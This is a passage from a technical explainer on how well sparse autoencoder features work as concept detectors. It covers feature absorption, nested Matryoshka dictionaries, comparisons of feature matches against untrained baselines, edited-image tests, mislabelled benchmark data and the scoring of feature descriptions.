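Now change the word feature's decoder direction from w to w + g. That feature can rebuild the activation for "short" alone. The general feature has to stay silent there, or the reconstruction would include g twice. It can do this if its encoder direction changes from g to g − w:

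on other S words: (g − w)·g = 1

on "short": (g − w)·(g + w) = 1 − 1 = 0

| Word | Dictionary | "Starts with S" fires at | "short" fires at | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other S words | Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other S words | Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short" | Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "short" | Absorbed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower penalty on "short". Many SAEs keep all decoder directions at length 1, which slightly reduces the advantage of absorption. The word feature would then have to fire at √2, about 1.4, which is still less than 2.

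Training can also reach absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues let the encoder direction be g − δw and the decoder direction w + δg, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total strength on "short" is 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, however small the weight λ on the penalty. The proof covers only dictionaries of this form, but small SAEs that the team trained on artificial data learned the same pattern. So did a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty but still benefits from absorption because it frees one of the limited number of active features for something else.

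The example depends on "short" always starting with S. If the specific concept sometimes occurred alone, the absorbing feature would add g where it didn't belong. A weaker link between the concepts can still reduce how strongly the general feature fires. In one artificial dataset, the specific concept came with the general one 95% of the time, and the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when its concept was present alone. In another, where the general concept varied a little in strength, the general feature fired at only 0.22 with both concepts at full strength, and didn't fire when the general concept dropped to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this weakened firing partial absorption. A user who raises the cut-off to improve precision will turn these weak firings into misses.

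To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but that all the main features for the letter missed. They counted a word as absorbed if a single other feature pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. They also found absorption in SAEs for two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

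First letters are probably an extreme case. Every word has a first letter, so thousands of word features could absorb a letter feature. But many other concepts also contain narrower ones, and the loss favours absorption there too, for example of a mathematics feature by an algebra feature. The misses are hard to notice because they are concentrated in a few cases. A feature with 95% recall overall may have zero recall on one word, and a random sample of its successes won't show a user which word that is. Chanin and colleagues see this as a particular problem for safety uses, such as a feature meant to catch all deceptive behaviour.

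### Recall when the true features are known

The comparison with first letters assumes that the model represents "starts with S" as one concept. Synthetic data avoids this assumption because the researchers choose the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their data so that absorption could occur. Of the 16,384 true features, 10,880 belong to family trees in which a child can be present only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. Siblings never appear together. The most common features are present in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000.

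The SAEs in this benchmark have 4,096 features, a quarter of the number of true features, because real language models presumably have more concepts than any dictionary can hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE feature to the true feature whose direction was closest to its decoder direction, then scored the SAE feature as a detector of that true feature. They trained five SAEs of each kind at each L0 and averaged the results over the dictionary.

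Simple counting explains much of why a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision on this data. Of the 34 true features present in an average sample, about 25 are among the 4,096 most common, according to the benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *synth sae bench*. If an ideal dictionary had one feature for each of those 4,096, an L0 of 15 would let at most 15 of the 25 concepts present have an active feature, so recall over all firings couldn't exceed 60%. With an L0 of 45, at least 20 of the 45 active features would be firing without their concept present, so precision couldn't exceed about 56%.

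| L0 | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 60% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 45 | 56% | 100% |

These limits from the counting argument apply to firings pooled over the whole dictionary. The benchmark's scores are averages over features, so they needn't obey the same limits. The argument still shows why someone training an SAE can't simply choose a high L0 to get good recall. It also shows that the best L0 depends on how many concepts a typical input contains, which nobody knows for a real language model.

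Part of the gap between the SAEs' best F1 of 0.88 and the linear probes' 0.974 may come from the cut-offs. Each probe had a cut-off chosen with labelled data to maximise its F1, while each SAE feature counted as firing at any strength above zero. The average F1 also leaves out every true feature that no SAE feature matched, and a dictionary of 4,096 features can have separate detectors for at most a quarter of the true features.

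Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, had the best F1 even though their reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came next, with JumpReLU scoring slightly lower at high L0.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, gave the best reconstructions but poor F1. They choose features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same true features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, these SAEs' reconstructions improved but their F1 fell. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between feature directions to rebuild the activations without finding the true features, so good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE's features are good detectors.

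It is unclear how well the benchmark's numbers carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made every concept in it a direction, but some concepts in a real model may not be directions. They also had to guess how many features to include, how strongly to correlate them and how hierarchical to make them.

### Nested dictionaries as a repair

Changing the size of the dictionary or L0 doesn't get rid of absorption. A smaller dictionary has less absorption but can represent fewer concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", because the name had its own feature.

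Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is meant to keep both. It puts its features in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries together. The smallest might use only the first 128 features, the next the first 512, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it, and the loss adds up all their errors:

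L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. An SAE with a sparsity penalty adds one for each dictionary as well.

The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose that the small dictionary contains only the "starts with S" feature, and that the full one also contains the "short" feature. If the general feature is silent on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing there and has an error of 2. If the feature fires, the error is only 1. With a penalty of weight λ on each dictionary, the total cost on "short" is

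1 + δ² + λ(3 − 2δ)

which is lowest when δ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the general feature would fire at 0.9 on "short". In an ordinary SAE with the same λ it would not fire at all. So the nested loss weakens the incentive without removing it completely.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption in practice. On artificial data with a hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that the general features kept firing whichever of their specific features were active, while those of an ordinary SAE stopped firing. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, absorption was much lower than in other SAEs, though reconstruction was slightly worse. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, also found that Matryoshka SAEs were much better at keeping concepts separate, and that their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

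Some of that advantage rests on weak measurements. *SAEBench* tests how well an SAE can remove one chosen concept or a spurious correlation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists both tests among those on which Matryoshka SAEs do best or nearly best. Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using these two tests to evaluate SAEs. The other tests were also noisier than people had assumed. The case for Matryoshka SAEs as detectors is stronger on synthetic data, where they had the best F1 against known true features.

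Matryoshka SAEs haven't solved the problem of recall, however. Tian and colleagues found that their average sensitivity also fell as their dictionaries grew, although the design was supposed to let them grow without losing quality. A comment under the Alignment Forum post announcing *SAEBench* suggests one reason. The argument for nesting depends on a small dictionary learning the general concepts perfectly, which seems to be false. In the "short" example, a dictionary with only one feature would do best if its direction leaned slightly from g towards w, because the two sometimes occur together and it has no other way to represent w. The general feature is then a blend of the two, and the larger dictionaries have to compensate for that.

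Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might be detectable after training, instead of being prevented. In the worked example, the absorbed "starts with S" feature has decoder direction g but encoder direction g − w, and the difference, w, is the direction of the word it misses. A user could in principle search a dictionary for such mismatches and list likely exceptions for each feature. Encoder and decoder directions can also differ for other reasons, so each entry would still need a test on real text.

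## Matching single features to human labels

Precision and recall measure how well one feature detects one concept. To judge a whole dictionary, researchers usually take a dataset where people have labelled many concepts and find the feature that best matches each concept. Searching thousands of features also produces good matches by chance, so a matching score means little unless researchers compare it with the score of a dictionary of meaningless features.

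### Keeping the best feature

The approach comes from computer vision. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues published Network Dissection, which judges the units of an image model by how closely they agree with concepts that people have labelled. Klotz and colleagues define the interpretability of SAE features in the same way. They turn each feature into a yes-or-no classifier with its cut-off at zero, calculate its F1 against every labelled concept, and keep the best feature for each concept:

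best feature for concept a = the feature l with the highest F1(yₐ, zₗ)

Here yₐ is the list of human labels for the concept, with a 1 for each image that has it, and zₗ is the list of the feature's outputs for the same images. The dictionary's matching score is the average of these best F1 scores. Computing it for 312 concepts and 4,096 features takes about 1.3 million comparisons.

### Good matches by luck

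Suppose that 10 images out of 1,000 show a purple bird, and that a meaningless feature fires on 10 images at random. Its expected F1 is 0.01. The chance that it hits three or more of the purple birds, which would give it an F1 of at least 0.3, is about 1 in 12,000. In a dictionary of m such features, the chance that at least one does this is

1 − (1 − 1/12,000)ᵐ

The chance that a dictionary contains at least one feature that looks like a weak detector of purple birds is 1% with 128 features, 29% with 4,096 and 75% with 16,384.

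A feature is much less likely to match a label by chance when there is more data. If 100 images out of 10,000 showed purple birds and a feature fired on 100 images, it would have to fire on 30 of the purple birds to reach an F1 of 0.3, while chance alone would produce one on average. Testing the best-scoring feature on new images also catches most chance matches.

When a concept is common, a feature can get a fairly high F1 just by firing on every image. Its recall is then perfect, and its precision is the share π of images with the concept, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). If half of the images show a person, the F1 is 0.67.

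An untrained SAE, whose weights still have their random starting values, keeps its advantage even with more data. Each of its features is a random direction in the activations of a trained model, which already places similar inputs near each other. Some random directions will therefore really separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and a larger dictionary is more likely to include a good one. The score of an untrained SAE of the same size shows how much of a match comes from the model and from searching over many features, and only the rest is due to the SAE's training.

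### Birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues used photographs of birds from CUB, which labels 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. They ran the photographs through two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, kept one activation vector per image, and trained four kinds of SAE with 128 to 4,096 features.

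Because one feature may cover only part of a concept, they also matched each concept to a group of up to three features, which detects the concept if any member fires. They built each group one feature at a time. After each choice, they set aside the positive images that the group already covered and looked for the feature that best matched the rest. They stopped when another feature wouldn't raise the group's F1.

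A later feature can make up for a miss but can't undo a false alarm, so the procedure works better if it favours precision. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing features by

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The invented counts below show why, for a concept that appears in 100 images. Features B and C fire on different images.

| | True positives | False positives | F1 | F₀.₅ |
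|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 80 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Feature B | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Feature C | 45 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| B or C | 95 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If we chose features by F1, we would start with A, and its 40 false alarms would limit any group that includes it to an F1 of at most 0.83. Using F₀.₅ instead, we start with B and then add C.

These groups work well when the SAE has split a concept into varieties, with one feature for each. They don't work for Klotz and colleagues' example of the striped belly, because the stripe and belly features must fire together. A group that needs only one of them to fire would also match striped wings and plain bellies.

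Groups of features nevertheless scored higher than single features for every kind of SAE, and the scores levelled off at about three features. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute in one TopK SAE, half of the attributes used five or fewer.

The untrained SAE's score rose steadily with dictionary size for both datasets and both vision models. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract it from the trained SAE's score. After this correction, larger dictionaries weren't always better. On the bird dataset with CLIP, BatchTopK SAEs did best with 512 features, Matryoshka SAEs with 256 and TopK SAEs with 2,048, while JumpReLU SAEs were still improving at 4,096.

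Scores were higher for everyday scenes, whose labels are fewer and more distinct. Using groups of up to ten features, a Matryoshka SAE with 256 features scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline, and one with 2,048 features scored 0.40 above it. But on both datasets, every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations. The activations contained information that the SAEs only partly captured in single features or small groups.

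On some popular measures of interpretability, trained SAEs did not score clearly higher than untrained ones. One measures the similarity between images that activate a feature, and it hardly changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations. Another measures whether an SAE keeps similar images close together, and untrained SAEs did better on it than trained ones.

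### Changing one attribute

A feature can match a label well by responding to something that usually appears with the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one label. In 2,933 pairs, they changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. In another 2,534 pairs, they removed one kind of object from a scene.

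They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. For a bird, the score is

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where Δ is the change in how often the features matched to an attribute fire. Suppose the features for "spotted breast" fire on 20% of the original pictures and 70% of the edited ones, and those for "plain breast" go from 80% to 50%. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. For scenes, only the removed object counts.

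Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on response to the edits, so their matches with the labels had not come from detecting the attribute. Among trained SAEs, those that matched the bird labels better usually also responded better to the edits, but there were clear exceptions. As TopK SAEs for CLIP grew, they matched the bird labels better, while their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off. The response to edits improved up to the same point, then declined for three of the four kinds of SAE. For the fourth kind, Matryoshka SAEs, it kept improving up to 2,048 features, though from a lower level.

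One match suggests how this happens. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, the top four images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one showed no ball. A tennis feature would likely keep firing if someone removed the ball from a picture of a tennis match. A larger dictionary has more of these narrow context features, and some of them will match a label better than a feature for the object does.

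The decline was much milder with DINOv2, and on birds the largest Matryoshka SAEs responded best, so large dictionaries don't always respond worse. The edited pictures are also imperfect. Reviewers in a blind check rejected about one in ten bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter. Features matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, which is debatable for birds.

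### Recovering features that researchers planted

If human labels don't match an SAE's features, the labels might simply describe the wrong concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by building activations from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and set its L0 to 20. They counted a direction as recovered if some feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

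When every direction was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, though all three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some directions were far more common than others, as concepts in real text are, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. Such a dictionary could match common labels well but have no features for rare ones.

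These results depend heavily on the set-up. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of true directions in 768 dimensions and how uneven their frequencies were. With 3,072 equally common directions, standard ReLU and TopK SAEs both learned dictionaries with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true one. With 12,288, the similarity fell to 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK, so TopK's success in the earlier experiment doesn't hold in general.

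Choi and colleagues recovered almost all of the true directions in all 16 of their settings when they replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that repeatedly adjusts the feature strengths to find the best ones for each input. The encoder is a weak point even when the dictionary is nearly right. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the correlation between learned and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 when they kept the dictionary and recalculated the strengths for each input. A feature can therefore have the correct direction but still fire less accurately than it could, which makes it a worse classifier.

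### Random parts in a real SAE

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the activations of two language models while keeping some of the weights at or near random values. In one version they fixed the encoder's directions, so each feature scored the activation along a random direction and training could adjust only its threshold and decoder. In another they fixed the decoder. In a third, each decoder direction could change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

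They tested each SAE with a feature probe that used only the best feature for each task. The tasks covered professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. The table gives the average accuracy for BatchTopK SAEs, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Model and layer | Fully trained | Random encoder | Random decoder | Decoder near its random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
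| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The random encoder is the most relevant comparison for classification, because a feature's encoder direction determines where the feature fires. The best random direction achieved 62% to 80% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. These SAEs had at least 73,728 features, so there were many random directions to choose from.

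The two versions with restricted decoders are weaker controls because their encoders could learn freely, so their features could become real detectors. The third version's decoder could also change substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a concept's direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

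For single features, the trained SAE was significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues' description of the random versions as matching fully trained SAEs is too strong. The gap was much wider when they examined 200 randomly chosen features instead of the best one for each task. When a language model used the features' descriptions to predict where they fire, its average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE, while only about 30% of the features with random encoders scored above 0.7. Training makes a large difference to the typical feature, and comparing only the best feature for each task hides much of that difference.

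### One concept per feature, many features per concept

A low best-match score could mean that features mix several concepts, or that each concept is spread over several features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues measured these two effects separately in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They used a grammar to generate sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

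They first estimated how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept. A feature's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. A concept's completeness is

C = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢ log Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is feature i's share of the total contribution to predicting that concept, and the base of the logarithm is the number of features. Completeness is 1 if one feature does all the work and 0 if every feature contributes equally.

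Disentanglement was high for all the SAEs, meaning that most features responded to one of the labelled concepts. Completeness was relatively low, meaning that a classifier typically needed about ten features before its performance stopped improving. Classifiers that used all the features recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The spread of a concept across several features is called feature splitting, and it explains how a dictionary can contain nearly all the information about a concept even though no single feature matches it well.

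The sentences had labels for only four concepts, which makes the high disentanglement less impressive. A feature that responded to both the past tense and giraffes would get a perfect score if no label covered giraffes. Mueller and colleagues also compared the best single feature for each concept with a linear probe, and the probes were clearly better unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

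Whether feature splitting counts as a fault depends on which units one expected to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025) therefore compares SAEs with a dictionary built using labels for one task, in which GPT-2 Small must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Recent kinds of SAE were competitive with the labelled dictionary at separating the task's concepts, although the study also found feature splitting.

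### Finding a feature by its description

All these searches use labels to pick the feature. Someone without labels would have to rely on the features' descriptions, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how much worse this works. It took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of features in SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and used a language model to write texts containing each concept. The test set also included difficult negatives, which used related words in a different sense.

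Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The table shows the mean AUC over all concepts and both models.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| The feature with that description | 0.695 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| The feature that best fits the training labels | 0.917 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
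| Difference between the average positive and negative activation | 0.942 |

Using 144 labels to choose a different feature raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, even though the test should have favoured the described features, since the concepts came from their descriptions. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the feature descriptions didn't identify it. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

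Even the best feature barely beat a classifier that only counted words. Wu and colleagues note that word counts benefit from regularities in machine-written text, so their score of 0.914 may overstate how well they would do on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the SAE features still did poorly.

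### Board games and proteins

People or models wrote the labels in these tests, so the labels can be wrong. Board games have exact labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on records of chess games and one on records of Othello games. The models saw only lists of moves, but a program can work out from the moves which piece is on every square. For chess, this gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

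Their coverage score averages the best F1 for each of these properties. They tried cut-offs from zero to 90% of each feature's maximum strength, and those between zero and 20% usually worked best. Higher cut-offs discarded more weak firings, which lowered recall more than it raised precision.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to rebuild the whole board from the features. In 1,000 games, they found every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its features fired. Using separate games guards against chance matches. The rule can also use features with low recall. For example, a feature that fires only on one common arrangement of pieces misses most positions with a knight on f3, but when it fires, it can show where several pieces are.

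Some features responded to more than single squares. One fired when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board, and another fired on moves that block a diagonal check by creating a pin. Karvonen and colleagues could score such features only for properties they had thought to list, so the scores depend on their ideas about chess as well as on the SAE.

For proteins, the labels already exist in the Swiss-Prot database, where biologists have recorded what many parts of known proteins do. *InterPLM* (2024) used F1 to match these records to SAE features from ESM-2, a language model that reads the amino acids in a protein chain as if they were words. It found stronger matches for the features than for the model's own neurons. It counted a feature only if its F1 with a concept was above 0.5 on both the data used for the search and a separate set.

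*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same method to 476 concepts and nearly 31 million amino acids. With SAEs for a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, 233 of the concepts (49%) had a feature with an F1 above 0.5. With an 8-million-parameter version, the figure was 15% or 20%, depending on the kind of SAE. All the dictionaries had 20,480 features, so the larger model's advantage didn't come from having more features to choose from. The larger model probably represents more of the biology clearly enough for a single feature to pick out.

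The 233 concepts had about 2,500 matching features, or roughly 11 each, partly because of how the method counts recall. A protein domain is a stretch of the chain with its own structure or function, and the method counts a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. Several features that mark different positions in the same domain can therefore all count as matches.

### Which concepts match well

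Features match best when a concept is common, is visually or textually distinct, and covers a whole object or region. In the larger protein model, 76% of the domain concepts had a match, compared with 49% of all concepts. Klotz and colleagues illustrate versions of the search for "giraffe", and every one found features whose top images were all giraffes. Features also matched some finer attributes, such as cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts.

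Matching works poorly for rare concepts. None of the four top images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to the small number of such birds in the training data. This fits the synthetic results, in which SAEs found mainly the most common directions.

Concepts that specify where a property appears are also difficult to match. The features matched to "orange upperparts" fired on orange birds, but in three of the four top images the orange was on the underside, so the SAE had learned the colour but not the body part. Even familiar objects can be matched poorly. In a larger dictionary, the best feature for "horse" had a dog and a bench among its top images. Some apparent failures are due to errors in the labels rather than the features.

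### Training a dictionary on the labels

Researchers who know in advance which concepts matter can train the SAE's features to match them. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using CLIP activations and 16,384 features. Its SAE learns a table that links each feature to certain classes. The method limits the links to an average of 40 per feature, so training can't link every feature to every class.

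An image's score for a class is the share of its active features that are linked to that class. If 8 features fire and 6 of them are linked to "Siamese cat", the score for that class is 0.75. Training raises the correct class's score relative to the others while improving the reconstruction. It adjusts both the encoder, which determines which features fire, and the table, which links features to classes. The SAE can then classify an image by picking the class with the highest score, without a separate classifier.

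For comparison, Stępień and colleagues built similar tables for ordinary, already trained SAEs, based on how strongly each feature was associated with each class. They also trained a ClasSAE on shuffled labels.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.2% |
| JumpReLU | 98.6% | 67.8% |
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 89.9% | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE, soft version | 93.4% | 75.0% |
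| ClasSAE, hard version | 91.0% | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE, L1 version | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.1% |

The soft version selects its active features the same way as BatchTopK but explains 93.4% of the variance instead of 97.3%. This drop disappears when the labels are shuffled, so it comes from fitting the real classes, not from the extra components. The gain in accuracy over the standard SAE is at most about four percentage points. BatchTopK's near-zero accuracy probably reflects the scoring rule more than the quality of its features, because those features did well when Stępień and colleagues tried to remove one class at a time without disturbing the others.

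That removal test, one of the two that Chanin advises against, suggests another drawback of ClasSAE. Removing only 20 features per class gave BatchTopK a score of 0.45 and the three ClasSAE versions 0.08 or less. Removing 600 gave ClasSAE about 0.5 and BatchTopK 0.05. ClasSAE seems to spread each class over many more features, so its dictionary is better organised by class but has no small set of features that someone could inspect to understand a class.

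The method also needs a label for every training image, and its matches are weaker evidence of how CLIP represents images. When an ordinary SAE has a feature for Siamese cats, that is some evidence that CLIP represents them as a distinct kind. ClasSAE's training would favour such features even if CLIP's own activations were organised in some other way.

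## When a feature and a label disagree

An F1 score counts every disagreement between a feature and a label as an error by the feature, but the label may be wrong. A bad description may also have led people to compare a good feature with the wrong label. In other cases, the feature may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, or the concept's boundary in the model may differ slightly from the one people use. All four produce the same false positives and false negatives, so telling them apart takes a further test.

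| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical | Judges who can't see the feature relabel a random sample |
| The description is wrong | An Italy feature described as researchers' names | Check whether the feature fires on new texts that fit the description |
| The feature responds to a correlate | Numbers that go with headlines from certain years | Use texts in which the correlate and the concept come apart |
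| The model draws the concept differently | A feature for something close to harmful intent | Check whether the feature or the label better predicts what the model does |

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, is a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a dictionary of a million features, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Its AUC on CoLA was only 0.76. But when they read the sentences it fired on that were labelled grammatical, they found "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco".

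They then had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and took the majority verdict as the correct label. It differed from CoLA's label on 25% of the sentences. They scored three classifiers against these verdicts: the single feature, a probe on 128 features, and logistic regression on raw activations, all fitted to the original labels. The three classifiers had about the same accuracy overall. On the sentences where the two labels differed, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst by a wide margin.

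That last comparison favours any classifier that follows the original labels loosely. On sentences where CoLA's labels disagree with the majority, the labels score 0% by construction, and a coin toss would score 50%. Logistic regression can fit the labels closely, errors included, whereas a single feature has only a weight and a cut-off to adjust. The feature's gains on the disputed sentences were also offset by errors on the rest. CoLA's labels agree with the majority on 750 sentences in 1,000, and the feature agrees with it about as often. If the feature was right on half of the 250 disputed sentences (an invented figure), it was right on only about 625 of the other 750, or about 83%.

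The majority verdict can be wrong too. Native speakers who judged a sample of CoLA disagreed with 13% of its labels. If 13% is the true error rate, at least 12 of the 25 percentage points are mistakes by the language models. Two of the five sentences on which the feature fired most strongly against the label put a verb phrase first for emphasis, as in "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". This construction is rare but grammatical, yet the three models rejected it. The feature also comes from a language model and may share their tendency to treat rare constructions as errors, so human judges would be a more independent check.

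Judging random sentences was the right choice. If Kantamneni and colleagues had rechecked only the sentences on which the feature and the label disagreed, every correction would have raised the feature's score, and they would have missed any sentence on which both were wrong. The evidence that CoLA contains many errors is good, but finding them didn't require an SAE, since logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences, including "Rub the cloth on the baby torn".

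### A good feature with a bad description

The Italy feature, with its AUC of 0.989, is a different case because the labels were correct. GPT-4o described the feature as "names of researchers and scientific authors", which can't explain how it separates Italian places from places in other countries. Another feature picked out places in the United Kingdom with an AUC of 0.978, and its description mentioned professional roles, locations and organisations.

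A high AUC shows that the description is inadequate, but not that "Italy" is the right replacement, because a feature for Italian-looking words would also separate Italian places from others. Such a feature would also fire on Italian surnames in author lists, which might explain GPT-4o's description. Testing the feature on new texts could show which description is right. A feature for researchers should fire on a list of Japanese physicists, one for Italian-looking words should fire on an Italian shopping list, and one for Italy should fire on an English sentence about the Colosseum.

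### Scoring a description

A feature's description implies whether the feature will fire on any given text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore treats the description as a yes-or-no classifier. The paper argues that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it fires explains most of the variation in how strongly it fires.

In the paper's detection test, a language model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In a second test, called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model has to judge whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description that gives the right words but the wrong contexts can pass fuzzing and do badly at detection. To compare ways of writing descriptions, the team scored each description on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each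 tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that don't.

The scores agree moderately well with people's ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples were better at ruling out passages where the feature does not fire, but they missed more of its weaker firings. A test that used only strong examples would not have detected these misses.

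For some features, no description of the input works well. One feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model produce words about reputation, and it fires where such a word is likely to come next. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the contexts before such words have little else in common. A description of the feature's effect on the output would be short and accurate.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. An earlier project had produced these descriptions for about 300,000 neurons, and the team drew 300 neurons at random from the 0.6% whose descriptions scored best. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the team checked whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also collected text on which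 the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description.

The neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Huang and colleagues call 64% the precision and 50% the recall because they are grading the description and take the neuron's firings as the truth. Grading the neuron as a detector of the described concept would swap the two names but leave the F1 at 0.56.

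These descriptions had originally scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and Huang and colleagues explain how that could happen. The original test used the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages will include one only about 0.5% of the time, so the test would almost always miss that half of the description is wrong.

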